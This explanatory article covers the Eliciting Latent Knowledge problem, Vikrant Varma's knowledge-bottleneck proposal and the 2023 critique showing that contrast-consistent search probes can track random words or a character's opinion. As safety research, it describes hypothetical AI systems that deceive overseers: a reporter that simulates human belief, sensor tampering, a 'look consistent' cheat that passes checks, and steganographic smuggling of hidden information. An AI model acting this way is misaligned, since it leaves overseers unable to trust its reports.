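# Vikrant Varma's critique of unsupervised knowledge discovery and the Eliciting Latent Knowledge problem

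## ARC's 2021 problem and Varma's 2022 proposal for solving it

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on the theory of making powerful AI systems safe, posed the problem in a December 2021 report. "Latent" means that the knowledge is inside the system but may not appear in its output. A system that predicts the world very well must have learned a great deal about it, but its developers usually see only the predictions.

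In early 2022 Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, co-wrote a prize-winning proposal for solving ARC's Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) problem. In December 2023 he and five colleagues at Google, including Sebastian Farquhar and Zachary Kenton, published a critique of contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a language model's knowledge without human-labelled answers. Part of that critique appeared in an earlier form in ARC's report, as the suspicion that a set of false answers can pass any consistency check a person thinks of. ELK is still open. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which makes a case for safety based on honest prediction, acknowledges that ELK "is not fully resolved".

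### The diamond in the SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem through an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner doesn't know how to operate them, so an AI does it. The core of the AI is a predictor, a neural network that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of this predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

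But some action sequences end with a fake on the pedestal, or with a robber who has put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and stolen the real one. The footage looks just as good, so the search doesn't reject these sequences.

An accurate predictor will forecast what the camera shows even after someone has tampered with it so that it no longer shows the room. To do that, it almost certainly has to represent the tampering somewhere, because the tampering determines what the picture looks like. The network therefore contains the fact that would change people's minds about the plan, but they see only a video of a safe diamond. Varma gave a more everyday example to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, in which you want to know whether your house is safe, but the model only predicts the next frame of video and an adversary has tricked the camera.

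More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, partly because a clever enough plan might fool every camera, and partly because they dislike the idea of continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They would rather ask the predictor whether the camera shows what is really happening.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means reading what goes on inside a neural network. As the network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a property of the input that someone can read from those numbers, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a robber is in the room. Researchers usually read a feature with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict the feature from the activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues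 (2023) describe ELK as a search for patterns in the activations that track the true state of the world even when nobody can trust the network's output.

### Two reporters with the same score

ARC's first idea is to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. ARC would train it only on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is clumsy, and people are sure of the right answers. ARC hopes that a reporter that answers honestly on easy cases will also do so on hard ones.

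To see how this could go wrong, suppose the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which and probabilities describing how. Anyone who observes some of the variables can use the net to infer the rest. The two nets may contain different variables. The humans' net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

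Training could produce a direct translator. This reporter finds the point that holds the diamond in the predictor's net, checks which of the human's options that point falls under, and answers accordingly. Or training could produce a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The direct translator gives the answer that humans *should* believe, and the human simulator the one they *would* believe. (The pair of terms has stuck: *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still introduces ELK with it.)

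Training lowers the reporter's loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels people supplied. The direct translator outputs T(x), the true answer in case x, which the predictor has computed. The human simulator outputs H(x), the answer a human would give. The developers kept only cases that humans get right, so T(x) = H(x) throughout the training set and the two reporters have the same loss. T(x) and H(x) differ in a case like the screen in front of the camera, where T(x) is "stolen" and H(x) is "safe". The training set contains no such case, because nobody could have labelled it correctly. If the labels include a few human mistakes, the simulator reproduces them and gets a lower loss than the translator.

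Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They proved that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system capable enough to do best under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour any one of several equally capable systems may still produce the simulator. So feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty, even when the feedback is perfect. The second theorem shows that this failure is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is. It also assumes that the humans and the AI divide the world into the same variables, which makes the problem easier than in ARC's own setting, where most of the difficulty comes from the mismatch between the two nets.

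### The builder and the breaker

ARC studies such failures through a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that strategy yields a bad reporter. The builder may show that the scenario is inconsistent, but if it is consistent, the strategy fails, however improbable the scenario. The breaker must also argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows this.

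This is worst-case ELK, the search for a method that works however training shapes the model. Average-case ELK requires only a method that works on the models we are likely to get. Christiano and colleagues chose the harder problem because they fear that a method good enough for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. They also note that finding a counterexample on paper takes far less time than running an experiment.

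The drawback of this choice is that a method's failure in the worst case reveals little about how it performs on real models. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that its bad scenarios "may or may not come up in practice". Mallen and colleagues instead ran experiments, training language models to make systematic mistakes whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They found that simple probes on the middle layers still usually recovered the right answer. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many different reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if even one of them reports tampering.

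Several rounds of the report's game concern better data. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then label the footage, since the operator knows what the trick was. The breaker responds by describing a reporter that draws the best possible inferences using human concepts. This reporter would catch every trick a human operator might invent but miss an attack that exploits physics no human understands.

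Christiano and colleagues turn to regularisers, extra penalties that depend on how a reporter computes its answers. A penalty on complexity fails if the predictor is so big that translating from it is more complicated than simulating a human. A penalty on computation time faces a similar but less decisive objection. A penalty on using "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late, fails if a reporter can work out what the human will believe from earlier variables than it needs to work out what is true. A year later, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano (2022) wrote that ARC had "given up on the easy outs" and moved on to detecting when a prediction comes about for an abnormal reason.

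### The "look consistent game"

The regulariser closest to Varma's later work penalises inconsistencies across different inputs. The developers run the same predictor on many inputs and compare the reporter's answers. Suppose two situations involve nearly the same actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only there is probably a human simulator.

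Christiano and colleagues also give a numerical example of a subtler sign of tampering. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault prevents it. Over all inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some inputs have an innocent-looking property X, such as actions that repeatedly access one memory location. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, so it assigns a 49% chance to tampering given X. A human notices X but sees no significance in it, and still puts the chance of tampering at 1%. The diamond will therefore look safe about half the time given X, while the human expects it to look safe 2% of the time.

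The human simulator has to explain all these safe-looking videos with human concepts, so either the vault protected the diamond or there was tampering. A human thinks the two are equally likely and needs only one of them to explain a video, so the simulator attributes half the videos to each. The direct translator instead reports the predictor's results, in which tampering is common, the vault rarely protects the diamond, and the two are unrelated.

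| Given X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both together | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | about 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the simulator's answers, the two events almost never coincide, far less often than they would by chance. Penalising such negative correlations would favour the direct translator. A human simulator handles each input separately, so a more general hope is that keeping its answers consistent across an enormous number of possible inputs might take more computation than answering honestly.

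The breaker replies that a bad reporter can stop imitating humans and instead play what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game", giving whatever answers survive the checks a human can apply. They ask whether such a cheating strategy exists and, if so, whether it is easy to carry out or would take more computation than direct translation. If a strategy exists and is easy to carry out, the regulariser fails.

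ARC suspects that some cheat can always pass the checks. Otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, and people don't find things out that way. They also rely on further assumptions, such as that simple models which worked in the past will keep working, to choose between several consistent stories. A cheat could get past the tampering check by starting as a human simulator, looking for pairs of events whose correlation would expose it, and shifting its answers in the opposite direction until the correlation disappears.

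The computation needed for the game depends mostly on the size of the human's model, which stays the same however large the predictor grows. Translation may need more computation as the predictor grows. One step of the cheat looks difficult because it requires knowing in which direction the human's expectations are wrong, and finding out seems to require running the full predictor several times. But a medium-sized model might be enough. If the human's net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N could find many of the human's errors with very little computation.

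This argument is weaker than the one about equal losses, where ARC could point to two reporters and show that they score the same. Here the breaker needs a cheat that nobody has written out in full, and a world in which that cheat takes little computation. Christiano and colleagues call the argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give direct translation a large computational advantage. The claim that a consistent cheat exists is harder to dispute, since it doesn't depend on how big anything is. A check that tests only for consistency will pass any consistent set of answers. This matters a great deal for contrast-consistent search, whose one consistency rule is much weaker than the checks ARC had in mind.

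### A predictor that has to ask

At the start of 2022 ARC opened the game to the public, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Entrants had to propose a strategy that survived every counterexample so far, even if it didn't solve ELK. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Ramana Kumar submitted one of the winning proposals, with advice from Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the 2023 critique.

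In ARC's set-up, the predictor works the same with or without the reporter, so the quality of its predictions doesn't depend on the reporter's honesty. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar proposed a design in which it does. The reporter has access to the system's model of the world, and the predictor must forecast the rest of the video by asking the reporter questions in something close to ordinary language. They call this a knowledge bottleneck.

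The whole system is trained to predict video. The questioning part learns by trial and error which questions lead to good predictions, and the reporter is also trained on human-made examples to keep its answers in natural language.

In one case from ARC's report, a thief puts up a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. A direct translator would report the screen, and the predictor could then allow for the rip. A human simulator would answer as a person who had noticed nothing would, so the predictor would forecast an undisturbed diamond and get the video wrong. Simulating a human therefore makes the predictions less accurate, as long as training includes enough situations that take superhuman understanding to predict. The assumption here is that the direct translator can put everything relevant into human concepts without loss.

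They list two ways the plan could fail. First, the reporter could pass hidden information through the bottleneck by steganography, which conceals a message inside an innocent one. For example, the choice between two phrasings of the same answer could stand for something else. Second, the reporter could still be a human simulator, while the predictor asks it only basic questions such as "what was the input?" and does the substantive reasoning itself. They propose penalising long or unpredictable answers, as well as questions and answers that don't resemble human ones.

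That deals with the simple kind of smuggling but, as one of the authors agreed when a reader asked, not the general kind. ARC had described a harder version, in which the reporter hides its message in its answers to questions that the footage doesn't settle. A crude example is a question about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A worse one is whether any tampering has taken place, because when a human can't tell, the reporter can use "yes" and "no" as a code. Proposals of this type still earned prizes because ARC considered the harder version a substantial extra assumption about how badly things could go.

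ARC raised a similar worry about a related idea, in which the predictor hands part of its work to another AI that reasons with human concepts. The predictor could describe a fictitious world containing a computer that runs exactly the calculation the predictor needs. The other AI would then do useful work on a description that has almost nothing to do with reality, so a description's usefulness to another AI doesn't guarantee that it is true.

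The second failure on the list is a loss of competitiveness. ARC wants a method that needs only a little more computation than training the same system without safeguards, since otherwise developers will be tempted to skip it. An attached reporter might add little computation. Forcing the predictor to work through human language could add much more, because it rules out any concept that has no short human description, and a penalty on long answers makes this worse. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar reply that the added computation may be modest if a high-level summary is enough for good predictions, with exchanges as plain as "is the diamond in the room" and "yes". That might well hold for many real systems, but it fails by construction in ARC's worst case, where the predictor's best concepts are ones that humans don't have.

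## Consistency search and the 2023 proof that it fits any feature

The knowledge bottleneck would have changed how developers train a predictor. A year after ARC's report, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, left the network unchanged and searched its activations instead. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to answer yes-no questions without labels showing which answers are right. The training relies only on the fact that if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong.

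They started from a concern close to ARC's, that training on human text or human ratings can teach a model errors that people make or fail to notice. They doubted that larger models alone would fix this, because the problem comes from what training rewards.

### How the method works

CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in their answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, the two answers might be "positive" and "negative". The network processes both texts, and CCS records the activations at the end of each.

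One text in each pair is true and the other false, but they differ more obviously in their last word, "yes" or "no". To remove this difference, CCS normalises the two groups separately. It subtracts the average activation of the "yes" texts from the activation of each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that both groups have the same average. Burns and colleagues hope that the main difference left within a pair is that one text is true.

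A linear probe then converts the activations of each text into a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into that range with a function called a sigmoid. Let p(yes) be the output for the text that ends in "yes", and p(no) the output for the other. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but never the network's, to make a loss as small as possible. For each question the loss is the sum of two terms:

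consistency term = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence term = min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The consistency term rewards negation consistency, which means that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 give a term of zero, while 0.7 and 0.7 give 0.16. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this requirement but be useless. The confidence term penalises such a probe, because that term is small only if at least one output is close to zero.

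After training, CCS averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), two estimates of the same probability, and answers "yes" if the average is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, so their scores rely on labels for this one choice. They suggest that conjunctions could be used to make the choice without labels, presumably because "A and B" is false whenever either part is.

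### The 2022 results and the appeal to ELK researchers

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which takes the answer the model rates as more probable, after correcting for any general preference for one answer. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and zero-shot prompting 67.2%.

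This average leaves out one of the six models, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was almost 13 points better on T5, which accounts for more than half of the average improvement, but about 2 points worse on RoBERTa. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed.

For ELK, the more relevant test is whether a probe still works when the model's output is wrong. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect on that model's behaviour. Its zero-shot accuracy may have fallen simply because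 the prefix was unfamiliar, in which case the experiment didn't test a model that represents the truth internally but outputs something else.

Probes also transferred between tasks. CCS trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so it can't have found only a quirk of reviews. But people had labelled all of these datasets, so a direct translator and a human simulator could both get these scores.

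CCS was attractive because it needs no labels. It has no human answers to imitate, and its developers could in principle train it on questions that nobody can answer. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) give another reason to avoid labels, which is that they record what people think is true, and there is no agreed way to label what a model knows. In a post about the paper, they explain that a labeller could easily confuse what they know, what they think the model knows, and what it actually knows. They had hoped to build a deception detector that compared a CCS probe's answers with the model's statements. They later added that labels are probably usable in many average-case versions of ELK, so doing without them matters most in the bad cases.

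### A perfect score for an absurd labelling

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by claiming that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. The first theorem by Farquhar and colleagues shows that, for any rule h that assigns 1 ("yes") or 0 ("no") to every question, some probe has zero CCS loss and gives the same answers as h.

The proof constructs a probe for any binary feature h by setting p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The two outputs add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is also zero. The probe's prediction is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which equals h.

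As an example, suppose the "answer" to a question is "yes" if the question contains a digit and "no" if it doesn't.

| Question | True answer | Label h | p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 | no |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 | yes |
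| Is Paris in Spain? | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 | no |

This probe is wrong about cats and arithmetic and right about Paris only by accident, but its loss is zero, the lowest possible. A probe that answered all three questions correctly would also have zero loss. Three yes-or-no questions can be labelled in eight ways, and each labelling has a probe with zero loss, even if the labels are chosen by coin toss. Filan suggested to Varma that a probe could just as well label "Are cats mammals?" according to whether Tony Abbott is the prime minister of Australia, and Varma agreed.

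If h is 1 for every question, the perfect probe outputs 1 for every text that ends in "yes" and 0 for every text that ends in "no", so it detects only the last word. The CCS loss can't exclude this probe, which is why CCS needs to normalise the two groups of texts first.

ARC never fully wrote out a cheat for its own, more elaborate checks. CCS checks only whether two answers to the same question are consistent, without comparing answers to different questions. A cheat for CCS can therefore treat each question separately and be described in one line.

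### Changing the answers without changing the loss

A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so no real probe is perfect in this sense. The second theorem therefore starts from an imperfect one. For any probe p and any labelling g, there is another probe with the same loss as p whose answers match g. This new probe keeps p's outputs on every question where p's answer already matches g, and replaces both outputs with one minus their value on the rest.

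Suppose that p outputs 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". The averaged answer is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, which means "yes". If g requires "no", the new outputs are 0.1 and 0.8, and the average becomes (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15. The consistency term stays at 0.01, since (0.9 − 0.8)² = (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01.

The original confidence term does change, from min{0.9, 0.2}² = 0.04 to min{0.1, 0.8}² = 0.01, so the total loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The term is small if either output is near 0, but an output near 1 does not reduce it, although it is just as confident. This pushes all outputs downwards. A probe that must give the same output for every text has the lowest loss at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

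Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this bias. They replace the term with a symmetrical one, which they also use in their experiments:

symmetrised confidence term = min{p(yes), p(no), 1 − p(yes), 1 − p(no)}²

Before the change, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. The smallest is 0.1, so the term is 0.01. The change only reorders the numbers to 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, so the term is still 0.01 and the total loss is 0.02 both times.

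The theorem strictly applies only to this corrected loss, but the original loss does little to support CCS. It can differ slightly between a probe and its altered version because, on each question, it is lower for whichever pair of outputs adds up to less than one. That has no connection with the right answer. The first theorem holds for both versions of the loss.

As Varma told Filan, everything then depends on which probe is easy to extract from a real network.

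### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that these probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be unable to express them, and that even if it can, training may not find them.

The digit example shows why the first limit matters. Its probe has to output a high number when the ending matches the label, that is, for a question with a digit followed by "yes" or a question without one followed by "no", and a low number otherwise. Suppose the activations record the digit and the ending only as two separate contributions. A linear probe can only add these, so its scores for the two matching combinations have the same total as its scores for the other two. The matching scores therefore can't both be high while the other two are both low. The probe can work only if the network has already computed whether the ending matches the label.

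The same is true of the probe that Burns and colleagues wanted, which depends on whether the ending matches the *true* answer. A defender of CCS could reasonably reply that working out whether the answer in "Are cats mammals? No" is right can help a model predict what comes next, while checking whether "no" matches the absence of digits has no obvious use. Filan made a similar case in the interview, arguing that most of what a sentence conveys is its meaning, so a network may well track whether it is true. Varma accepted that truth might be the most prominent thing in the activations for simple statements, but doubted it for texts in which the model also represents other people's beliefs.

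The theorems show that the loss gives no reason to expect a truthful probe rather than some other one that the network makes available. They don't refute the claim that few features in a language model behave like truth, since most labellings correspond to nothing that any network represents. Farquhar and colleagues write that the success of CCS becomes "an empirical claim about inductive biases", meaning the tendencies that lead training to one solution rather than another with the same score. These may depend on the prompt, the model or the optimisation method, and nobody has a strong argument that any of them favours knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think the burden of proof should fall on those who expect linear probes to find it, which seems fair for a method meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. In their experiments, linear probes sometimes learned irrelevant features,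 such as which of two random words ended the prompt.

### A simpler method with similar answers

CCS does only slightly better than a method with no consistency term, which suggests that consistency is not what leads it to the truth. Burns and colleagues also tested principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique that finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. They subtracted the "no" activations from the "yes" activations in each contrast pair, applied PCA to the differences, and answered each question according to which side of zero its difference fell on along that direction. This method averaged 70.1%, about a point below CCS.

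They took the result as a sign that truth is a salient feature, one that strongly separates the activations and is therefore easy to find. In May 2023 the researcher Scott Emmons pointed out that, because PCA was roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS, most of CCS's performance seemed to come from the contrast pairs and very little from the new loss.

The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues largely support Emmons. In every case they checked, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. (Independent methods that are right 90% and 80% of the time would both be right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 2%, so they would agree on 74%.) This alone is fairly weak evidence, since any two methods will agree more often than independent ones if some questions are harder than others. The accuracies are stronger evidence. On Chinchilla, a language model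 with 70 billion parameters, PCA and k-means (a basic clustering method) did at least as well as CCS on unmodified prompts, and their results varied less between runs.

It isn't quite true, however, that PCA takes no account of consistency. Emmons had also argued this, and Varma found it plausible when Filan raised it. Let A be the score that some direction gives to a "yes" text and B the score it gives to the matching "no" text. PCA looks for the direction in which A − B varies most, and

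Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when A and B tend to have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. For example, scores of 1 and −1 differ by 2, but scores of 1 and 1 differ by 0. Subtracting one half of a contrast pair from the other therefore already favors some of the same properties as the CCS loss. This helps explain why the two methods agree, and it means the conclusion applies only to the explicit consistency term.

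Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately by training probes with only one of them at a time. They used Llama 2 and five datasets on which CCS works well. With the confidence term alone, average accuracy was between 81% and 100%, close to that of the full method. With the consistency term alone, it was between 60% and 70%. Blocking the useless solution of always answering 0.5 by other means didn't close the gap, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that solution.

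They explain that a probe can give confident outputs only if its scores are far from zero, and that the easiest way to get such scores is to follow a direction in which the activations vary a lot. The confidence term therefore pushes the probe towards salient features. The consistency term does not, because in a direction where the activations hardly vary, both outputs stay near 0.5 and add up to one whatever the texts are about.

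Schouten and Bloem also found the best evidence that CCS isn't equivalent to PCA. When they read the activations at the full stop after the answer, instead of at the answer itself, PCA dropped to 51–56% on three datasets where CCS typically scored 92–98%. The accurate direction was now only the second or fourth strongest. PCA had probably chosen a direction along which the activations varied a lot overall, but which didn't separate the two halves of each pair. They conclude that a probe should look for *relative* consistency, where the scores in a pair cancel out much more than their size would suggest.

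Features other than truth can also pass that test. The COPA dataset asks which of two events is more likely to be the cause or effect of a third. On COPA, the most contrast-consistent direction in Llama 2 mainly separated unpleasant events, such as "His guests went hungry", from pleasant ones, such as "His guests were gracious". The second most consistent direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

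## The 2023 experiments: probes that found random words and a character's opinion

The theorems don't show which probe CCS finds in a real network. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues modified ordinary prompts to include a feature unrelated to the right answer, then checked whether the probes learned that feature instead.

They used three language models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. Each experiment compared a default prompt, similar to those Burns and colleagues used, with a modified one. For both prompts, they ran CCS, PCA and k-means with 50 random seeds each. For CCS, the seeds changed only the probe's initial weights. A probe trained on the correct labels served as a ceiling, and a probe with random weights as a floor. The labelled probe worked well in all the experiments, so the correct answer could still be read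 from the activations.

### Two random words

The first experiment used film reviews. The default prompt turns each review into a contrast pair, with the sentiment labelled "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. The modified prompt adds one word to the end of both texts, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

On Chinchilla's default prompts, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews accurately. With the extra word, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means now sorted the reviews by their last word. Many CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy, while others seemed to track neither the word nor the sentiment. Varma told Filan that he and his colleagues had tried hard to work out what these other probes had learned, without much success. He thought the probes varied because many different solutions have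 a low loss, and a probe's starting point determines which one it reaches.

Burns and colleagues trained ten probes and kept the one with the lowest loss, to guard against unlucky starting points. This probably wouldn't have helped here. Varma recalled that the probes with lower losses were the ones that had found the extra word.

The result varied by task and model. When the task was to choose between two topics for a text, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla still mostly found the right answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the random word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added words than the other two models, though some of its CCS probes also learned the random word.

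### Alice's opinion

Examples in real datasets don't end in "Banana", so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduces Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gives a review, followed by Alice's opinion that the review is positive or negative, chosen at random. It ends with the question "What do you think?" and one of the two labels.

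The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. This time CCS was consistent across seeds. One mention of Alice's view was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, and in Chinchilla the effect appeared at every layer that Farquhar and colleagues examined. For T5-FLAN-XXL a single mention was too weak, so they had Alice repeat her view. With five mentions, the probes usually predicted her view in that model as well.

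In the third experiment, the prompt shows Alice classifying three texts by topic. She gets an album right and two companies wrong, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the answer "company". A fourth text follows without her opinion, and half the time it is about a company. On Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give for companies while doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer for both.

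Farquhar and colleagues point out that a plot of the activations still shows separate clusters for companies and other topics, so these methods could have split the data that way. That is weaker evidence than a probe actually giving wrong answers. The effect also didn't appear in the other models. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate with either prompt, and T5-11B's CCS probes scored only about 60% on non-company topics even with the default prompt. The third experiment is therefore evidence about one method on one model.

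### Changing the instructions

The fourth experiment adds no distracting feature. It uses TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and the task is to judge whether a given answer is true. One modified prompt begins with an instruction to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. Another attributes the same instruction to a "Professor Smith". Both raised accuracy on Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means. On the T5 models the differences were less systematic, and most of T5-11B's results were near chance.

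Farquhar and colleagues regard such instructions as irrelevant to what a model knows. One could reply that "take this literally" changes what the question means, and that TruthfulQA's labels assume a literal reading. Either way, the researchers could tell which prompt worked best only because they had labels, which is a practical problem because CCS is meant for questions without them.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) found much the same on another model, Mistral-7B, and another dataset. It proposes sorting contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately to remove distracting features. This helped when there was a distracting feature to remove, but not with changes of wording, where PCA scored 66% with the default prompt and 79% with each of the other two.

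### How a linear probe can find "Banana"

The first experiment puzzled Sam Marks, a researcher who studies how language models represent truth. Both texts in a pair end in the same extra word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give both the same output and have a high CCS loss. To get a low loss, the probe has to detect whether the *label* matches the *word*, with "positive" and "Banana" (or "negative" and "Shed") counting as a match. This feature is an XOR ("exclusive or"), which depends on whether two other features agree or differ. The network must already have computed it, as with the digit labelling.

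A simplified model shows what happens if it has. Let ℓ be +1 for the label "positive" and −1 for "negative", let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. Suppose the activations are a sum of five directions:

activation = ℓA + wB + sC + ℓwD + ℓsE

Subtracting the "negative" text from the "positive" one cancels B and C, because both texts contain the same review and the same extra word. It leaves 2A + 2wD + 2sE. Normalisation removes 2A, which is the same for every pair, and what remains is

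2wD + 2sE

E is the direction that Burns and colleagues wanted to find, since it encodes whether the label is right about the review. D encodes whether the label matches the extra word. If the two are at right angles and D is longer, PCA will return D. Normalisation affects both in the same way, because both are XORs of the label with something else. Cluster-norm can remove D by putting "Banana" and "Shed" pairs in different clusters, but if the clusters followed the sentiment instead, it would remove E.

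Marks doubted that D existed. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that models do represent such XORs linearly, even where they have no obvious use for them. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, recalls thinking this "absolutely bonkers" and running experiments to prove Shah wrong. (He adds that Shah had made the claim only for the case in the paper, and guessed that it was a common pattern elsewhere.)

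Marks had two reasons for doubt. The first was that probes often work on data somewhat different from their training data. If someone trains a probe for feature a on data where feature b is always false, a and "a XOR b" are identical in that data, so the probe should learn a mixture of the two and fail once b is true. The second was that there are about 2ᴺ ways to combine N features by XOR, and a network can't have room for all of them.

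He tested Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on statements about where cities are. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and some contained "not". A linear probe could read "Alice XOR not" almost perfectly, although he could think of no reason for a model to compute it. Probes could also read every other XOR he tried. After he centred the statements with and without "not" separately, much as CCS does with its labels, a probe could no longer read "not" but could still read the XORs. He concluded that Rohin had been right and that he had been wrong.

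Commenters only partly replicated the results. One reader, using a different model, could read two features with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%. A probe can reach 75% without any XOR feature, because "a or b" gives the same answer as "a XOR b" in three of the four possible cases.

The XORs were also less salient than the features they combine, which helps explain why ordinary probes still generalise. In Marks's data, "not" lay along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. The XOR could still be the most prominent feature in the banana experiment because subtracting one half of each pair from the other removes the features that would normally hide it. In the simplified model, D only has to be longer than E, not longer than B or C.

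The reason it should be longer than E is less clear. Varma suggested to Filan that Chinchilla is a fairly weak model without instruction tuning, and that a random word "breaks" it. Internet text sometimes glitches in this way and then repeats the stray word, so the word is very useful for predicting what follows. He expected random words to affect instruction-tuned models less, which fits the results for T5-FLAN-XXL.

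Marks and Shah still drew different conclusions about CCS. Marks thought researchers might be able to manage distractions like "true according to Alice", which are limited in number, but not arbitrary combinations of features. He would feel better about CCS if the XORs turned out not to matter in practice. Shah replied that "true according to Alice" is useful for a model to represent. He liked probes and contrast pairs, but would nearly always train with labels.

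### Did the probes find Alice's beliefs?

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they don't know whether the probes in the Alice experiments detected a character's beliefs, though the results seem to show this. In the second experiment, the word "positive" or "negative" appears once in Alice's opinion and again in the label, so the probe might only detect whether the two words are the same. A network could represent that without representing Alice as having beliefs.

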